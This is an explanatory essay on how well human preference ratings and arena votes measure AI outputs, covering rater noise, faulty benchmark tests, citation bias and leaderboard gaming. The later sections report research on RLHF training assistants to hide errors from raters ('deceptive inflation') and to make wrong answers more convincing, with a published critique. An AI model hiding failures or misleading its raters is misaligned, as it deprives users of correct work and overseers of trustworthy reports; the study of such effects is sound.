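To estimate how common this is, the researchers looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM cases and 36% of the PluriHarms cases. The PluriHarms figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers judged that four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in how harmful they were. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, one-sixth of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

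Random answers distort pairwise comparisons less than absolute ratings. Suppose a third of raters guess, while each of the others picks the better answer 60% of the time. The guessers split evenly, so the better answer's share falls to about 57%, but it still wins with enough votes. Now suppose the correct harm score for a request is 90, and a third of raters choose a number at random between 0 and 100. Their scores average 50, which lowers the overall average to about 77. More raters would not bring it back to 90, because random guesses average out to the middle of the scale whatever the correct score is.

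This may help explain what Ghafouri and colleagues found when they divided the PluriHarms raters by consistency. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters raised the average scores and changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Filtering for consistency does not necessarily produce better verdicts. A rater who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone who mostly uses the top of the scale has less room to vary, so filtering could favour severe raters over careful ones. It also cannot detect raters who interpret the question differently but consistently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

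### Errors in the criterion

The criterion used to check votes can also be wrong. Votes on code, for example, could be checked against SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests that check whether a model's repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or one-sixth of the whole set.

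Faulty tests can make raters look less accurate than they are. Suppose a programmer judges correctly whether a repair works 90% of the time, while the tests give the wrong verdict on 15% of repairs, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. The programmer and the tests agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of cases. An analyst who trusted the tests would conclude that the programmer was wrong 22% of the time, more than twice the true rate.

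Running the tests again would not help. If a test requires a function name that the problem never mentioned, it will reject every correct repair that uses another name. Such a test is reliable but not valid, like the majority preference for the dangerous green bean instructions.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This is a different fault, because a model that has memorised a solution can pass a good test. The result is then correct for that repair but a misleading guide to how the model would do on a new problem.

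When raters and a criterion disagree, somebody therefore has to examine individual cases before deciding which is wrong. Which cases they choose affects which errors they find. OpenAI's audit looked at problems that models often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct repairs. It would mostly miss tests that accept faulty repairs, because models would appear to have solved those problems.

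## AI tasks that preference ratings measure well

When raters and a criterion disagree, either can be wrong. They should disagree less often on tasks where the rater can experience or check most of what matters before voting. Three conditions make this likely:

- The rater's liking is the quality sought. If someone wants a birthday message that makes them laugh, nobody else can judge it better.
- The effect appears at once. Someone who asks for a picture of two cats can count the cats.
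- The rater already holds the reference. An author who asks for a shorter version of their own draft knows what they meant to say.

An output can meet one of these conditions for some of its qualities but not others. For example, a synthetic voice may sound pleasant but misread a telephone number.

### Liking as the quality sought: creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), by Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts with the better text in each pair labeled. Two-thirds of the pairs are in English and the rest in Chinese, and they cover 51 kinds of writing, from poems to product manuals. The aim was to isolate taste, so software first removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

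The labels come from 11 annotators who had experience judging creative work and eight hours of training. They scored each text individually, rather than comparing texts directly, on a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit for publication and 2 meant competent but predictable. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length or some other confounding feature.

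The majority rule is a weak test of agreement. If each of the three annotators prefers one of the two texts, at least two will agree, even if they choose at random. The rule can exclude a pair only when some annotators give both texts the same score. The paper gives no agreement rate for the labels. The researchers also selected pairs with a clear gap in scores, so the set can't be used to estimate how often readers disagree about creative writing in general.

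The paper describes the texts in each pair as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians were closer, at about 962 and 792. Some of the preference may therefore be for length, or for the detail that longer texts contain. The scoring guide also reflects a particular taste because it marks down predictable writing, which some people may want in, for example, a thank-you letter.

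There is no independent test of whether a poem is moving, so the study measured how often reward models picked the text that annotators preferred. Four models that return a single number did so 52.7% of the time on average, little better than chance. That average is uncertain because two of the four have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. The best model that wrote out its reasoning first reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The labels are therefore predictable enough that they are not mostly noise, although length could be part of what makes them predictable.

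Even a perfect record of which answers readers like would not measure how much the answers vary. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. A reader who sees the river metaphor once may reasonably like it and vote for it, without being able to see that thousands of other people received the same one.

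### Liking as the quality sought: synthetic voices

Listeners can judge a voice as they hear it, and a large study suggests they do so consistently when the voices differ enough. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. They first tested whether applicants could tell a clean recording from a degraded one. More than 1,900 native speakers then made over 120,000 comparisons. For each comparison, the rater saw the text, heard two anonymous clips and made an overall choice. The site locked that choice before asking about six qualities, such as expressiveness and intelligibility.

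With all seven systems in the comparison, about 100 raters produced nearly the same ranking as the full panel. A statistical model trained on some of the languages also predicted listeners' overall choices in five other languages from their six detailed ratings, with 86% accuracy. This shows that listeners' judgements were coherent, but it is not an independent check, because the same people gave both the ratings and the choices and may have adjusted the ratings to justify their choice.

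The systems in that study were far apart, with the best winning 70% of its comparisons and the worst 19%. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) found that listeners agree less when the differences are small. They analysed six public collections of ratings, including one with many audible faults and one with clean speech from four commercial systems. For each pair of clips, they split the listeners at random into two halves and compared the majority verdicts. The halves agreed 81% of the time on the faulty speech but only 53% on the commercial voices, where chance would give 50%.

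Asonitis and colleagues also report a higher figure for the commercial voices. On pairs with a clear majority, 76% of listeners sided with it. But this figure excludes pairs that split listeners evenly, and some clear majorities arise by chance. Fifteen people judged each pair, and if they all chose at random, 11 or more would agree on about 12% of pairs. The comparison of halves is a better guide to whether a new panel would reach the same verdict.

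Ratings could not rank these four systems, since each won between 49% and 51% of the votes. This may matter little if listeners like the voices equally. But as with the professionals in GDPval, the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether listeners are indifferent or have firm, opposite preferences.

In *TTA-Bench* (2025), a study of audio generated from text descriptions, expert and non-expert listeners gave significantly different ratings on four of five measures, probably because the experts were stricter.

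Listeners can also like a voice without checking its words. On the commercial voices, speech recognition software found no errors in 72% of clips, and listeners preferred the clip with fewer errors only about half the time. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) found that listeners reliably detect errors in pronunciation, stress and phrasing that automatic quality scores miss. But a passenger who hears the wrong gate number in a clear, natural voice has no text to compare it with, and will probably rate the announcement highly.

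### Immediate effects: images

Raters can compare an image with its description in seconds, but how well it matches is a separate question from how good it looks. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) measured the two separately in a test of StruPO, a system that rewrites a user's prompt before an image generator receives it. On one set of prompts, annotators preferred the look of StruPO's images in 71% of cases and the look of images from a rival system, VisualPrompter, in 15%. For the match with the prompt, they slightly favoured VisualPrompter, by 36% to 31%. If annotators had only voted for the better image overall, their votes would have combined the two judgements in unknown proportions.

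*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) used a narrower question. Annotators judged images only on their match to the prompt, by checking the objects, counts, colours and positions it mentioned. Each pair contained one image that matched and one that looked more typical but didn't match, such as a yellow banana when the prompt specified a green one.

*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) indirectly compares human preferences with a measure of accuracy. The researchers trained image generators with rewards for visual details that software can verify. Three annotators then compared 400 pairs of images without knowing which model had made each image, and chose the one they preferred given the prompt. All three favoured the newly trained models on each of five sets of prompts. Training for verifiable accuracy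 thus also produced images that people preferred, although this does not show that the annotators caught every mistake.

The table gives annotator agreement in these studies as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Study | What annotators judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* | Appearance | 0.40 |
| *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* | Match with the prompt | 0.43 |
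| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | Overall preference | 0.49 |
| *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* | Match only, detail by detail | 0.68 |

The last value is an average over pairs of annotators, with individual pairs ranging from 0.41 to 0.87. It is not strictly comparable with the others, because it gives partial credit for near agreement and because the researchers built each comparison to have a right answer. Kappa can also look low when raw agreement is high. In the study with 400 pairs, when two annotators both chose an image, they chose the same one 84% of the time, and much of the remaining disagreement was about when to declare a tie.

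Images made from long prompts are harder to rate because the rater has more details to check. *TIT-Score* (2025) considered absolute ratings unreliable for such prompts and asked 15 trained annotators to choose between two images instead. But comparing images doesn't help if an annotator overlooks a detail in the prompt.

An image can also match its description and still be inaccurate. A diagram of the heart may show every part that a student asked for but connect an artery to the wrong chamber, and a student who is learning anatomy from it won't notice.

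### Immediate effects: web pages

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena votes against more careful judgements by asking graduate students to judge a sample of text comparisons again, using search engines to verify facts. The students agreed with the original votes 72% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The models in those comparisons are long out of date, but the method is still useful.

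Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied a similar check to web pages in *WebDevJudge*. They took 100 comparisons from Arena's web development site, ran both pages in each, and asked two experts which page was better. The table shows how often the verdicts matched.

| Verdicts compared | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and original voter | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Expert and expert | 91.3% | 65.0% |

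When both judges picked a winner, they usually picked the same one, so much of their disagreement was about whether either page was better.

These figures give a rough estimate of voters' accuracy, assuming that one page in every untied pair is better and that judges' errors are unrelated. Two experts who are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 91% of pairs, and a voter who agrees with such an expert on 77% would be right about 80% of the time. Voters' true accuracy could be higher, because the two experts may share professional tastes that ordinary users don't have. If so, some votes that look like errors are real preferences.

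Before drawing the sample, Li and colleagues also removed unclear requests and pages that were blank or failed to load. Voters will almost always choose correctly between a working page and a blank one, so votes on the whole site may be more accurate than this check suggests.

Other studies report good agreement among people with time and instructions. In *ComUICoder* (2026), five developers with at least two years' experience compared pages by set criteria and reached 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa. In *LongWebBench* (2026), three annotators' total scores for long pages correlated at 0.78 to 0.85. Neither result measures how well a hurried visitor to an arena would do.

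Raters can judge how a web page behaves only by using it. In *WebCoder* (2026), professional annotators checked pages against lists of requirements and disagreed mainly about interactions, such as whether a filter narrowed a list correctly or whether the page blocked an action that went over a limit. Votes therefore measure the parts of a page that people try. They don't reflect security flaws in the code, or faults such as a booking form that fails when two customers choose the same time.

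### A reference in hand: summaries and edits

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is the classic study of ratings for summaries. The researchers, at OpenAI, hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The raters could read the whole post, which was usually short. The trained raters agreed with the researchers' choices 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

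Stiennon and colleagues used the ratings to train a model whose summaries people preferred to those written by the posts' authors. The model's summaries were longer, which explained part of the preference, but people still chose the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. When raters scored accuracy, coverage and coherence separately, models trained on ratings did better on all three than models that had only learned to imitate human summaries. These more detailed scores are still human judgements rather than an outside check, but they make it unlikely that raters had rewarded fluency alone.

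A later study, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023), was less reassuring. In it, people scored summaries of news articles with and without access to the article, and the two sets of scores were strongly correlated. People can't judge whether a summary is faithful to an article they haven't seen, so raters who had the article were probably still relying largely on what they generally like in a summary. Liu and colleagues proposed a narrower task, checking whether a summary contains particular facts, and found high agreement among annotators.

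A reference therefore helps only if the rater knows it well or takes the time to consult it, just as readers judging a translation must understand the source text. People who ask for a summary of their own meeting notes meet this condition better than paid raters who read an unfamiliar article once.

Ratings should be even more reliable when people rate edits to their own drafts, because software can mark every change. The author can see that a sentence was cut and knows why it was there. But authors are poor judges of whether a new reader will understand the text. Suppose a draft says that "the manager told Sam that she had resigned". The author knows who resigned, so an edit that leaves the sentence unchanged gets a good rating, even though a colleague may think the wrong person resigned. Similarly, the rating of a summary doesn't reflect whether it includes what an absent colleague will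 need to know, unless the rater knows it too.

### When people want different things

When the goal is an output that people like, each rating is valid for the person who gave it, but the average may not match anyone's opinion. Suppose half the guests at a wedding would rate a daring toast five out of five and the other half would rate it one. Its average would be three, the same as for a dull toast that everyone rates three. A couple who saw only the averages wouldn't know that half the guests would dislike the daring toast.

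Jiang and colleagues measured how common such divisions are for open-ended requests. They took 50 prompts from real conversations with a chatbot and collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers, on a scale from one to five. They also collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers. To measure disagreement, they used entropy, which for options with shares p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

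With two options, a vote of 24 to 1 has an entropy of 0.24, and a vote of 13 to 12 has an entropy of almost 1, the maximum. Most of the study's pairwise comparisons had entropies towards the higher end, because raters often disagreed about which answer was better. For some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether reward models and language models acting as judges could predict the average human rating. Both were less accurate on answers that people rated about equally and on answers that divided opinion. The researchers conclude that these systems work as if everyone shared one idea of quality.

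Any predictor would show some of that decline. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so an average of 25 ratings has a random error of 1/√25 = 0.2. If the answers' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, a perfect predictor would correlate with the measured averages at √(0.36/0.40), or 0.95. Among answers of similar quality, whose true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2, a perfect predictor would reach √(0.04/0.08), or 0.71. The drop in correlation is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in reward models than it appears. This argument does not apply to the divided votes, although some of them may be guesses.

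### The dispute over a single score

A public ranking combines such votes into one order. Haghtalab and colleagues devised the electorate in which 60% of voters rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. They also propose a test of whether a ranking neglects a large group. They call a list of the top k models "locally stable" if no more than 1/k of users prefer any single model outside the list to every model on it.

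In the divided electorate, the top three of the standard ranking fail this test. They are a, b and c, but 40% of voters, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. Moving f up to third place solves the problem because the top three then include the majority's two favourites and the minority's favourite.

To find out whether this matters in practice, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from Arena's data on 20 leading models. They divided the users into 20 groups, one for each major category of prompt, and gave each group the ranking that real votes produced in that category, with some individual variation. When users within a group had very similar tastes, the ordinary ranking failed the test for the top four and top five models. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with a great deal of variation it passed in every case. The researchers' own rankings always passed.

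This is evidence that a single ranking can fail to reflect a large group's preferences, but not that Arena's ranking does. Haghtalab and colleagues inferred the groups from prompt types and did not measure individual users' preferences, so a person who asks for both code and a poem belongs to two groups. The failures also occurred only at one or two list lengths.

There is a good case for a single score when people mostly agree or when someone needs one decision. A company that has to choose one default voice for a telephone service cannot act on a separate ranking for every caller. In Anand and colleagues' study, the same system came first in nine of ten languages, so one ranking would have misled few people about the best choice, although the order of the next three systems changed with the language. A single score also needs much less information. Arena can combine single votes from millions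 of visitors, whereas the alternative method has to ask each user for several comparisons and choose later ones based on earlier answers.

The defence is weaker than the result across languages suggests, because speakers of one language can have different tastes. The winning system won 70% of its comparisons, which could mean that each listener preferred it about 70% of the time, or that 70% of listeners always preferred it and the rest never did. In the first case it is a good default for everyone, but in the second almost a third of callers would be happier with another voice. The published rankings are the same in both cases, but each rater judged 150 sentences, so an analysis of individual raters could distinguish them.

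Developers can also use the votes without reducing them to a single ranking. In February 2026, Arena released Max, a service that uses more than five million votes to send each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well. This helps someone who wants both code and poems, but it doesn't help when two people type the same request for a wedding toast and one wants a daring joke while the other wants something their grandparents will enjoy.

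## Hidden defects and what happens when ratings become the training target

A user who asks a chatbot what year two countries signed a treaty may be unable to judge the answer, even though any mistake is already on the screen when they vote. Someone with enough time or knowledge could find the mistake, whereas nobody can yet know the results of a five-year plan. The problem also differs from a disagreement over taste, since two wedding guests who disagree about a toast can each judge how much they enjoyed it.

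### Why facts, citations and code are hard to check

Checking an answer usually takes much longer than reading it. If an answer makes eight factual claims and each takes two minutes to look up, a full check takes 16 minutes, which is longer than most people will spend on a vote.

Citations shorten the search, but a link to a real page on the right subject looks like evidence even if the page contains nothing about the claim. The citation's accuracy is a credence quality for a user who doesn't open the link.

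A fault in code may affect only a few inputs. Suppose a program gives the wrong result for 5% of inputs, and a user tests it on inputs chosen at random. Three tests have a 14% chance of revealing the fault (1 − 0.95³), while 34 tests have an 83% chance. Real users tend to try ordinary values, such as a booking for two people next Tuesday. Many faults appear only with unusual ones, such as an empty list or a very large number, so real users' chances of finding a fault are probably lower.

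### Votes on answers with citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues studied how people vote on answers from models that search the web (*Search Arena*, 2025). They added a section to Chatbot Arena where users compared two of these models without knowing which they were. In seven weeks from March 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. Only about a fifth of the prompts asked for a simple fact. The rest mostly asked for things like recommendations, explanations or a synthesis of several sources.

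To check that users were not voting at random, three experts judged a sample of 100 comparisons. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the similar check on web pages, experts agreed with voters 77% of the time. This fits the prediction that votes are less accurate on factual answers than on visible behaviour, but with samples of about 100 the difference could be due to chance. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted, so some disagreements may also have arisen because the experts did not know.

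The researchers then added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient for citations was 0.209, which means an answer with a lead of one unit on the study's normalised scale would have about a 55% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer, up from 50%.

The researchers also tested whether the citations supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into individual claims, compared each claim with the cited page, and labelled the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so users favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, but the sample may have contained too few of them to detect one.

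The simplest explanation is that many voters notice links without opening them. However, the data are correlational. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. A page that doesn't support a claim may also still be useful to someone who wants to read more about the subject.

Users were also less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia, sometimes for good reason. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too static for recent news. In one example, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information.

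Another test suggests that votes contain some information about facts. Miroyan and colleagues entered the same Gemini model in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and hid the citations so users could not count links. Over 544 comparisons the two versions did about equally well, but users preferred the one with search when they wanted to look up a fact (p = 0.012). The researchers think these users responded to more precise dates, names and figures. Such details are a reasonable sign of accuracy if they come from a web page, but a model can also invent them. Arena's audit of newer models also found only a weak link between votes and accuracy.

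### What a single score left out in 2023

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined how much each kind of error lowers a rating. One group of crowd workers scored outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and a separate group marked whether the same outputs contained any of ten kinds of error. The models tested are long obsolete, so the results are weak evidence of how often current chatbots make mistakes.

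Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. False statements, and answers that misrepresented information in the request, lowered it much less. Readers notice a refusal immediately but can mistake a false statement for a true one, so the smaller effect of errors could mean that people didn't care about them or that they didn't see them.

A second experiment tested whether crowd workers noticed errors. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively, then checked a sample of the outputs for errors themselves. The workers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more when the writing was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers'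 own marks were not strictly unbiased, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse this pattern.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68. People may have rated answers highly because they sounded confident, or good answers may have seemed more confident. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF on many human preferences, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. One model is weak evidence about RLHF in general, but the result raises the question of what happens when developers train models on ratings with such biases.

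### Measuring quality and training for approval

Ratings can measure existing outputs fairly well and still be a poor target for training. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, half of them correct, and a rater approves any program that passes two simple tests. All 50 correct programs pass, and so do 10 of the faulty ones, so 83% of the 60 approved programs are correct.

The developer now trains the model to win approval, and the model learns to avoid the faults that the two tests catch but not the others. It still writes 50 correct programs, but 40 of the 50 faulty ones now pass. The rater approves 90 programs, of which only 56% are correct. Approval has risen by half, but the model is no better at writing correct programs. The rater is as careful as before and the tests are the same, but after training, passing them is no longer such good evidence that a program is correct.

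The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. His observation is now known as Goodhart's law.

Training doesn't always have this effect. A model can also get higher ratings by producing better outputs, as InstructGPT seems to have done. The result depends partly on how much of an output's quality raters can detect, and partly on whether it is easier for the model to improve its outputs or to make them look better.

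### A rater who sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF rewards when a rater cannot see everything a model does. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log of the results.

Their model uses three quantities:

- G(s) is the true value of a sequence of events s, such as a failed installation.
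- O(s) is what the rater observes of those events.
- B(s′ | o) is the probability that the rater gives to events s′ after observing o.

The rater estimates the value of what happened by averaging over all the events that could explain the observation:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The rater chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these estimates as the scores. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so given enough comparisons, it learns G_obs instead of G and trains the assistant to maximize the average of G_obs.

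Lang and colleagues call the average estimated value J_obs and the average true value J. A rater overestimates an outcome when G_obs is above G and underestimates it when G_obs is below G. Compared with the best possible behaviour, training can then fail in two ways:

- Deceptive inflation means that raters overestimate the assistant's work more on average, and J_obs is higher as a result.
- Overjustification means that raters underestimate its work less on average, but J is lower. The assistant has paid a real cost to make its work look as good as it is.

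"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater and does not require any intention on the assistant's part.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if no behaviour has both the highest J and the highest J_obs. The difference J_obs − J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Training produces a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best behaviour would, so this difference must grow. It can only grow if overestimation goes up (deceptive inflation), underestimation goes down (overjustification), or both.

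### A numerical example

Suppose an assistant's attempt to install software succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points to the user, a visible failure −2, and skipping the installation 0. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user carries on without knowing that the software is missing.

Skipping the installation and hiding a failure both leave an empty log. The rater thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, so they value an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1. The table compares the three kinds of behaviour.

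| Behaviour | True average value | Average value in the rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the installation and show any error | 2 | 2 |
| Attempt the installation and hide any error | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |

Showing errors is best for the user, but hiding them gets better ratings. RLHF would therefore train the assistant to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. A rater who suspected that more than 40% of empty logs came from failures would prefer the assistant that shows errors.

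A rater can also be too suspicious. Suppose instead that errors always appear in the log, but a successful installation normally leaves it empty. The assistant can add a long report that proves its success, but having to read it lowers the value to the user by one point. A very suspicious rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log means success and a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing. This rater therefore gives an empty log 0.6 points. The average rating is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.7 without a report and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.5 with one. Training would favour adding the report even though the user would be better off without it, which is called overjustification.

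If the rater instead gave an empty log a 50% chance of meaning success, the log would be worth 3 points, and the assistant would get the best ratings by skipping the installation.

### How far the model applies

The theorem assumes that raters calculate average values, that they follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the same events always produce the same log. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not reason this way. The theorem also describes the behaviour that would get the best ratings, which real training may not find, and it doesn't give the size of the loss.

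The most important assumption is that the rater does not know how the assistant behaves. A rater who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly would give correct ratings on average. In the first example, such a rater would realise that if an assistant always attempts the installation and hides errors, an empty log means the installation failed. The estimated value of hiding errors would then fall from 2.5 to its true value of 0.5. Experience could therefore correct the ratings, but only if somebody shows raters the hidden failures and the developer then collects new ratings.

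Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the training method by adding information about what the rater believed. In four small simulations, this produced the best behaviour in three, one of which they attributed to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. Raters' choices cannot show how much better one outcome is than another if the two look the same to them.

### An experiment on approval and correctness

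In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training raises approval without improving the work. They used two small language models and two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote solutions to problems that had an average of 34 tests each.

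The researchers trained the models with three different signals:

- For the reading task, they used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments.
- In a second version of the reading task, they used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.
- For programming, they rewarded solutions that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

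They then asked people to judge whether outputs from before and after training were correct, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five people judged answers to the reading task, with three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgements.

The table shows the results. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

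| Training signal | Change in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness hardly changed. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the rise there was not due to less effort. Faulty programs had become harder to read and more likely to pass those tests. In the reading task, wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented.

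When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed signals caused the problem, rather than training in general.

The reading task was very hard for the raters. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 4,000 words, which is too long to read carefully in three minutes. Even before training, participants were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results therefore apply best to hurried raters, though many arena voters are probably hurried too.

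### Criticism of the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code and argued that major bugs may explain much of the result. One of their objections is that the first reward model for the reading task was given the question and the two answers but not the passage, which real raters can consult. Without it, the model can reward an argument for sounding plausible but has little basis for rewarding the right answer.

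Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one of the experiments, ran it again and found no evidence for the original claim. One failed replication doesn't show that the effect never occurs. They object to the evidence that ordinary RLHF had this effect here, but say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

Wen and colleagues defended the two simple tests used as the training signal for programming by showing that they matched people's judgements almost as well as people matched each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively. This is evidence that the tests measure what people approve, but it doesn't show that training on real ratings would have the same effect as training on the tests. Different people would try different tests on each program, which would make it harder for a model to pass by avoiding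 a few predictable faults.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that training a model on a poor signal can make its incorrect outputs more convincing to people with little time. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens when developers train models properly. The models were also far less capable than current ones, and it is unclear whether the problem gets better or worse with capability. A more capable model is better at producing correct work, but its mistakes are probably also harder to spot.

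### The Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Maverick, one of Meta's Llama 4 models, reached second place on Chatbot Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this confused users, who found it worse than some models ranked below it. The version ranked on the arena was not the one Meta had released to the public.

The arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to the statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). It published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons, added the public version to the site and changed its rules.

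Users were disappointed with a different model, so their reaction doesn't prove that the customised version was inaccurate. Voters may have judged correctly that they liked the version they saw. But a company had tuned a model to voters' preferences and used the resulting score to promote another model.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the arena before releasing Llama 4. They argued that a company gains an unfair advantage by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and the study began after they noticed that one of those models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

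To demonstrate the problem, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. The scores did differ only by chance, but a company that published only the higher one would still have gained 17 points.

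The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported their simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

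Separating luck from real differences in appeal resolves part of the dispute. Suppose a company tests 27 versions whose true scores with voters have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the random error in each measured score also has a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The best of 27 normally distributed scores is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version leads the average one by about 28 points, half from luck and half from real appeal.

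As Arena says, new votes will remove the 14 points that came from luck, but the other 14 will remain because voters really do prefer this version. Arena regards this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is a benefit if the version won by being more accurate or useful. But if it won through bold headings or a confident tone, new votes will contain the same shared error as the old ones.

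Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought the arena's first public reply had missed the main point, that companies could hide the scores of versions they did not release. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many versions a company had tested and how each had scored. Readers could then better estimate how much of a lead was due to selection, but they still would not know what voters had liked about the winner.

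Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at the same time, it would label the resulting score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. New votes correct for the part of a score that came from luck, but not the part that came from voters actually preferring that version.

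### Training on arena data

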